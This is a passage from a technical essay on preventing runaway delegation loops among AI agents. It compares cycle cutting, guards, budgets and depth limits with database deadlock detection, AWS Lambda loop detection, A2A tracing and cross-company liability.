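Software could turn the idea into a guarantee by tracking something it can count. For example, it might require each sub-agent's file list to be shorter than its caller's and contain no new files. A job with 40 files could then produce a chain of at most 40 invocations. However, the Coder could no longer send all its files to the Reviewer and get them back for correction, so the guarantee would rule out many useful loops.

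### Unrolling, merging and banning cycles

Narayanan and Nagaraj unroll a loop by making a separate copy of each agent for each round, so n agents and a limit of T rounds give nT vertices. The operator records this limit in an inventory of agents, and the software that runs the agents enforces it.

With four rounds, the software team would have 24 vertices. Forward edges stay within a round, return edges lead to the next one, and the last round has no return edges. A chain has at most 16 invocations and three returns. If each copy runs only once and combines all the requests that reach it, the run has at most 24 invocations. If each request starts a separate job, the maximum rises to 326. Running each copy once uses fewer invocations but is slower, because the Coder cannot fix a failing test until every possible request from the previous round, including a new plan after a failed release,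 has arrived or the system has ruled it out.

Merging treats a whole strongly connected component as one unit. *SpecForge* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this to program code, not teams of agents. Its system improves written descriptions of functions, handling each function only after everything that function calls. Functions that call one another in a circle have no such order, so the system merges them and improves their descriptions together.

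Merging each component into a single unit always produces an acyclic graph, but the cycles remain inside the units. In the software team, all six agents would become one unit, which would hide the loop without reducing the risk of it running indefinitely, so an operator would still have to set a limit inside the unit. Merging is more useful for a large organisation, which could set one budget for each component and have no cycles in the delegation between components.

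A more drastic merger would replace all six agents with one. The loops between agents would become loops inside that agent. It would also have permission to write, approve and release code, which would defeat much of the purpose of a separate Reviewer.

Programmers can also forbid cycles from the start. Dev Leader documents a warning from a tool that looks for a topological order in each declared graph before the program runs. In the example, the Planner calls the Reviewer, the Reviewer calls the Coder, and the Coder calls the Planner. The suggested fix removes the Coder's call to the Planner, so the Coder becomes the last step. For work that needs repetition, the documentation recommends handoffs or a group chat with stopping conditions. The loop then runs through a different mechanism, which needs its own limit.

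This kind of ban adds no overhead while the system is running, and the programmer who sees the error probably knows which edge is least useful. But the tool checks each named graph separately. If one graph lets the Planner call the Coder and another lets the Coder call the Planner, both pass, although together they contain a cycle. The tool also doesn't check undeclared calls.

### The alternatives in the software team

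The table below compares the methods for a request that enters at the Planner. It assumes each invocation calls each permitted contact at most once. "Corrections" means new coding jobs from the Reviewer, not improvements the Coder makes after getting a result back.

| Method | Agents reachable | Corrections still possible | Most invocations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 6 | any number | unlimited |
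| Cut the four return edges | 6 | none | 6 |
| Guard those edges, three uses each per run | 6 | 3 in the run | 66 |
| Guard those edges, three uses each per chain | 6 | 3 in each chain | 717,822 |
| Ten turns in total, with handoffs | 6 | a few, if agents need few turns | 10 |
| Depth limit of two delegations | 5 (no Deployer) | none | 6 |
| Depth limit of three delegations | 6 | 1, without another review | 11 |
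| Depth limit of nine delegations | 6 | 3 with review, then a release | 231 |
| Ancestry check, no repeated agents | 6 | none | 6 |
| Budget of 64, divided equally | 6 | 1 with review, 1 without | 64 |
| Statement of work kept | 6 | any number | no proven limit |
| Four unrolled rounds, each copy runs once | 6 | 3 | 24 |
| Merge the component | 6, inside one unit | depends on the unit's limit | depends on the unit's limit |
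| Ban cycles, removing the return edges | 6 | none | 6 |

Several of these totals change if an agent can repeat a call within one invocation. Neither the four-edge cut nor guards on the return edges would prevent such repeats. The turn limit, the budget and the unrolled schedule would still hold, because they limit the total directly.

An operator can combine a shared budget with guards. A budget of 66 invocations would cap the whole run even if agents repeated their calls. Guards on the return edges would stop one disagreement between the Coder and the Reviewer from using most of that budget. A guard requiring a person's approval on Deployer → Planner would prevent a second release from starting automatically after the first failed.

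## Who can see the loop, and who can cut it, while the agents are running?

An operator who plans cuts or guards before deployment works from code and configuration, and has time to weigh each edge and test the team afterwards. Software that cuts a loop during a run has only the calls logged so far, and may have seconds to decide. The code and the log give different graphs, and a cycle can appear in one but not the other.

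### Permitted edges and observed edges

A graph built from configuration usually includes edges that no run uses. Breaking every cycle among Malla and Siby's five specialists could take ten cuts, even if ordinary shopping tasks never use most of the edges between them. A graph built from logged calls leaves out the unused edges, so it tends to need fewer cuts.

But it also leaves out edges that the agents have not needed yet. Suppose 2% of the software team's jobs end in a failed release. There is about a 13% chance that none of the first 100 jobs fail, in which case the log contains no call from the Deployer to the Planner. An operator who relied on this log would find only three cycles and might remove Researcher → Planner, Tester → Coder and Reviewer → Coder, leaving the cycle that can affect a live service. Logs can also have technical gaps. AWS's *Tracing event-driven applications* warns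 that a trace may be incomplete if linking it to other traces makes it too large.

Configuration can also miss edges. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes markets where agents advertise tasks, other agents bid for them, and the delegating agent chooses a bidder, so nobody can list those edges in advance. Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, a standard for communication between agents from different vendors, also lets agents discover one another's capabilities.

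Software can check each new edge as it appears. Removing an edge never creates a cycle, and adding an edge from A to B creates one only if B can already reach A. In that case, the software can refuse the edge or guard it. The refused edges form a minimal feedback arc set, because each would close a cycle with edges already in use. The set may be far from minimum, since the order of arrival determines which edges the software refuses. In the earlier example with a hundred specialists, the software refuses one edge if A → B arrives last, but a hundred if the specialists' edges back to A arrive last.

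### How databases break deadlocks

For decades, databases have had to break cycles while they run. A transaction is a group of reads and writes that a database treats as a single step. It locks the data it uses so that other transactions can't interfere. A deadlock occurs when transactions wait in a circle for one another's locks.

In an example from MySQL's *InnoDB Data Locking*, Abe has read a number in file A and wants to copy it to file B, while Basil has read a number in file B and wants to copy it to file A. Each has locked the file the other needs to change, so neither can continue.

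A wait-for graph has one vertex per transaction and an edge from X to Y if X is waiting for something that Y holds. Abe and Basil form a cycle with two edges. The database can't safely remove just one edge, because that would mean releasing a lock early. If it released Abe's lock on file A, Basil could write 0 there and Abe could then write 10 to file B. The files would disagree, although either transaction alone would have made them match. The database therefore removes a vertex by cancelling one transaction, undoing its changes and letting the application try again.

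The cancelled transaction is called the victim, and databases try to choose one that is easy to undo. According to MySQL's *Deadlock Detection*, the database tries to pick a small transaction, meaning one that has inserted, updated or deleted few rows. According to Microsoft's *SET DEADLOCK_PRIORITY (Transact-SQL)*, users can give each session a priority from −10 to 10, and if the priorities are equal, the database cancels the session that takes less work to undo. These weights take almost no work to obtain, whereas measuring the value of a delegation edge can take thousands of test runs.

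Finding the set of victims with the lowest total weight is hard, however. *The Generalized Deadlock Resolution Problem* (Jain, Hajiaghayi and Talwar, 2005) explains that this set is a minimum-weight feedback vertex set if every transaction needs all the locks it has requested. *On Minimum Cost Recovery from System Deadlock* (Leung and Lai, 1979) proves that minimum-cost recovery is NP-complete and proposes three fast heuristics.

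Operating systems and databases generally also use heuristics, both to break dependencies and to choose victims. Other work is waiting while the computer decides, so a long search for the best answer could easily take more time than it saves. The cycles also tend to be short. Jain and colleagues cite the database researcher Jim Gray, who said that deadlocks in practice come from cycles of two or three. Cancelling the transaction with the smallest penalty on each cycle is optimal if no two cycles share a transaction. If they do, the total penalty can be higher than necessary. Suppose X is in one deadlock with Y and another with Z, and the penalty is 3 for cancelling X and 2 each for Y and Z. This method cancels Y and Z for a total penalty of 4, but cancelling X alone would break both deadlocks for 3.

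MySQL also limits the search. If more than 200 transactions are on the waiting list, it treats this as a deadlock and cancels the transaction that was trying to check. On very busy systems, the operator can turn detection off and rely on a timeout, which cancels anything that has waited too long. A timeout is simple, but Jain and colleagues note that it gives no guarantee about the cost.

### Finding a cycle without seeing the whole graph

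A single database can inspect its own wait-for graph, but a network of separate computers may have no central place where the whole graph is visible. *Distributed Deadlock Detection* (Chandy, Misra and Haas, 1983) gives a method that works without one, and proves that it detects every deadlock and reports no false ones, provided messages arrive eventually and in order.

The simpler version of the method applies when each process needs everything it has asked for. It uses short messages called probes. Each probe names the process that started the search, the sender and the receiver. Leaving out some details of how the computers manage their own processes, the method works as follows:

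1. A waiting process starts a search by sending a probe to each process it is waiting for.
2. A process that receives a probe discards it if it is still working or has already given the sender what it asked for.
3. Otherwise, if this is the first probe it has accepted from this search, it sends a new probe to each process that it is waiting for itself.
4. If a probe gets back to the process that started the search, that process is waiting for itself and is deadlocked.

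Suppose four agents in the software team are each waiting for the next one, and none will accept new work until its own answer arrives. A search started by the Planner sends four probes:

| Search started by | Sender | Receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Planner | Coder |
| Planner | Coder | Reviewer |
| Planner | Reviewer | Deployer |
| Planner | Deployer | Planner |

The fourth probe reveals the deadlock. The Planner can identify the Coder, which it is waiting for, and the Deployer, which sent the last probe, but not the whole route. A search sends at most one probe for each ordered pair of communicating processes, so six agents that all communicate with one another would need at most 30 probes.

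Other methods collect pieces of the graph from different computers and can report a cycle that never existed. *Distributed Deadlock Detection*, a set of lecture notes from Florida State University, describes a method that can do this because each computer records its piece at a different time. MySQL's copy of its own graph can have the same problem, so MySQL rechecks a suspected cycle before cancelling anything.

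Logs of agent calls can mislead in a similar way. If the Coder calls the Reviewer on Monday and the Reviewer calls the Coder about an unrelated job on Tuesday, a graph that combines both days contains a cycle, even though no task went around it. Software that looks for live loops should therefore group calls by the request that started them before checking for cycles.

### Deadlocks stand still, but delegation loops don't

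Deadlocked transactions "are not going anywhere", as MySQL's article puts it, so the database has time to copy the graph, search it, check the result and choose a victim. The only harm in the meantime is delay.

A delegation loop keeps spending money and taking actions while software examines it. The accounting agent in Mandiant's report spent about $14 a second, so it would have spent about $700 before a timeout as long as MySQL's 50-second default expired. A database can undo a victim's changes, but an operator can't recall an email or reverse every effect of a faulty release.

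Probes generally can't find a live delegation loop either, because at any moment at least one agent in the loop is usually working, and that agent discards the probe. This is right for detecting deadlocks, since a working process may still produce an answer. Chandy and colleagues point out that a process might wait forever for another that is stuck in an endless computation. Detecting this would require solving the halting problem, and no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will ever stop.

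A cycle in a wait-for graph proves that the transactions in it can't continue by themselves. A loop detector has no such proof, because an agent that has failed nine times to fix a test may succeed on the tenth. The detector therefore has to use a threshold, and will sometimes stop a loop that was about to finish.

Some circular delegation is a deadlock. In Malla and Siby's attack, work came back to an agent that was still waiting for an answer. If that agent could handle only one job at a time, the agents would wait for each other forever, and a probe would find the cycle.

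Probes could also map the delegation graph if every agent passed them along all its permitted edges, even while busy. A returning probe would then show that a loop is possible, not that one is happening.

### Loop detection in AWS Lambda

Amazon Web Services (AWS) stops live loops in Lambda, a service that runs a customer's program, called a function, whenever a certain event occurs. For example, a new message in a queue might trigger a function that processes an order. If the function mistakenly writes its result to the same queue, it triggers itself again and again. On 31 August 2026, AWS (2026) announced that its loop detection, which is on by default, now covers all commercial regions. Lambda functions are usually ordinary programs, not AI agents, but the problem is much the same.

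Each event carries a short piece of text called a tracing header. *Detecting and stopping recursive loops in AWS Lambda functions*, by Puthran, Murari and Shrikhande, shows a header with a code for one function and the number 5, meaning the function has run five times in this chain of events. When a function sends the event on, AWS's software development kit increases the count. After about 16 runs in one chain, Lambda blocks the next run. Because the header counts returns to the same function rather than every hop, a long chain of different functions doesn't reach the limit.

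What happens to the blocked request depends on how it arrived:

- If another program called the function directly, that program receives an error.
- If the event did not require an immediate answer, Lambda sends it to a store for failed events, provided the customer has set one up.
- If the event came from a queue, Lambda keeps retrying it and blocking it until it reaches the queue's retry limit. The queue then moves it to its own store for failed messages, if it has one.

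The block can affect unrelated work. Functions often take several messages from a queue at once. Lambda applies the highest count in the batch to all of them, so one looping message can cause Lambda to drop the whole batch.

According to AWS's *Use Lambda recursive loop detection to prevent infinite loops*, the detector covers loops among functions and through four other AWS services, for queues, file storage, notifications and events. It can't detect a loop that passes through DynamoDB, AWS's database service, or one where a function uses an old version of AWS's software development kit. It would presumably also miss a loop inside a single run of a function, such as an agent that keeps calling a model, and a loop through another company's software, unless that software returned the header.

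Each event also seems to carry its own count, so the limit would not restrict branching. If every run sent two events back to its own queue, there could be 65,535 runs before every branch reached the limit of 16.

AWS's email and dashboard alerts can arrive up to three and a half hours after it blocks a loop, but a separate counter records the block immediately. The alert delay matters less than it would if a person had to stop the loop.

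Blocking one chain leaves the cause in place, so the next order could start the same loop. AWS recommends reducing the function's capacity to zero (removing a vertex, in graph terms), disabling the trigger (removing an edge) or correcting the code. Lambda blocks whichever call exceeds the limit, without looking for the lowest-weight edge to cut. Customers who want a loop can turn detection off for that function.

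### Loops between organisations

AWS can do this because it runs the functions and the queues and supplies the programming kit. Agents from different organisations often don't share a platform. For example, a travel company's agent might delegate to a booking firm's agent, which delegates to a payment firm's agent, which delegates back to the travel company's. Each company can see the delegations to and from its own agent, but not the rest of the loop.

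The companies may want to keep the whole delegation graph hidden. Tomašev and colleagues note that an agent in the middle of a chain may not wish to reveal its supplier to its client. A2A also lets agents work together without access to one another's internal state. Without the whole graph, nobody can compute a minimum feedback arc set. Even if a neutral organisation collected every edge, each company would have a reason to exaggerate the weight of its own edges.

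Without a common platform, an edge can be cut only if the caller stops calling or the callee refuses. Every company on the loop is a caller on one edge and a callee on another, so any of them could break the loop alone, but each would prefer another company to do it.

For example, suppose the loop costs each of the three companies $200 a day. The cheapest cut would cost the payment firm $300 a day in lost business and cost the other two nothing. Cutting would save $600 a day in total, but the payment firm would be $100 a day worse off, so it has no reason to act. If the other two each paid it $60 a day, all three would gain. To make this deal, they would have to know that the loop exists and who is on it.

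Refusing only the request that has come back would block far fewer calls than refusing every call on an edge, but a company can only do this if it recognises its own request when it returns.

### What messages between agents carry

MuleSoft's documentation shows that A2A messages can include an identifier for the conversation and a list of earlier tasks. These help only if every agent reuses them when it passes work on. If the booking agent starts a new conversation with the payment agent, under a new identifier, the work may look like a new job when it gets back to the travel company.

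Version 1.0 of A2A added a way to list the tasks in a conversation. But the Agentic AI Foundation explains that an agent sees only the tasks it has permission to see, so the travel company could not normally follow its request into the payment firm.

Google's *A2A Extensions* describes an optional protocol extension that provides a trace of an agent's calls to tools and other agents. If a called agent also supports the extension, its trace can appear inside the caller's, but an agent without support leaves a gap. The trace is part of the response, so it may come too late if each agent in the loop is waiting for the next to answer.

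An agent can require its callers to support an extension. The A2A software documented on pkg.go.dev, a directory for Go programmers, includes an error for callers that don't. A company could use this requirement to refuse requests it can't trace, but it would also refuse harmless ones.

A2A does not appear to have a standard hop count or list of the agents that have handled a request. An extension could make loops recognisable without exposing anybody's suppliers. Each agent would add a random code to the request, remember that code, and pass on the codes already there. An agent that received its own code would know that the request had come back, while the code would mean nothing to other agents. The request would then act as a probe, and agents would pass it on even while busy. The method would fail if even one agent dropped the codes.

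### Authority and liability

Recognising a loop doesn't determine who has the authority to stop it or who should pay for the damage. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes that each agent carry a signed credential from a human owner who is accountable for the agent. In one example, Alice allows an agent to trade up to $50,000 between two set times, and she can revoke the permission before it expires.

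An expiry date on the credential would eventually stop an agent in a loop nobody had noticed, but perhaps not before it had run up a large bill. Revoking the credential stops everything the agent does under it, so it is closer to removing the agent than to removing one edge.

*Overlaying Governance* (2026) has the system keep checking the chain of delegations during the run to decide whether an agent may act. A delegation can have a maximum depth, or be valid only if enough parties approve it, such as two out of three. Companies that find a loop could require joint approval for the edge that closes it, so that no single company could restore that edge.

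Tomašev and colleagues expect that tasks will sometimes bounce between agents that are barely qualified to do them. They suggest a waiting period before an agent can bid again, and fees that rise when agents delegate the same work too often. A rising fee could lead the payment firm to cut the loop even if nobody could see all of it. They also suggest that a sudden fall in an agent's reputation, or suspicious behaviour, should automatically cancel permissions all along the delegation chain. These are proposals, not results from a working system.

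In their framework, liability follows the contracts. If a fault by C harms A, and A hired B, who hired C, then A claims against B and B claims against C. This works for a chain, but in a loop the claims can lead back to the first claimant. The travel company claims against the booking firm, which claims against the payment firm, which claims against the travel company.

A "liability firebreak" could end the loop. At a point set in advance by contract, an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask a human for new authority. If the edges with firebreaks form a feedback arc set, no loop can continue unless someone accepts liability or approves another round. Without seeing the whole graph, the companies could cover every loop that crosses a company boundary by putting a firebreak on every edge between two organisations, but this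 would also interrupt a lot of work that was never going to loop.
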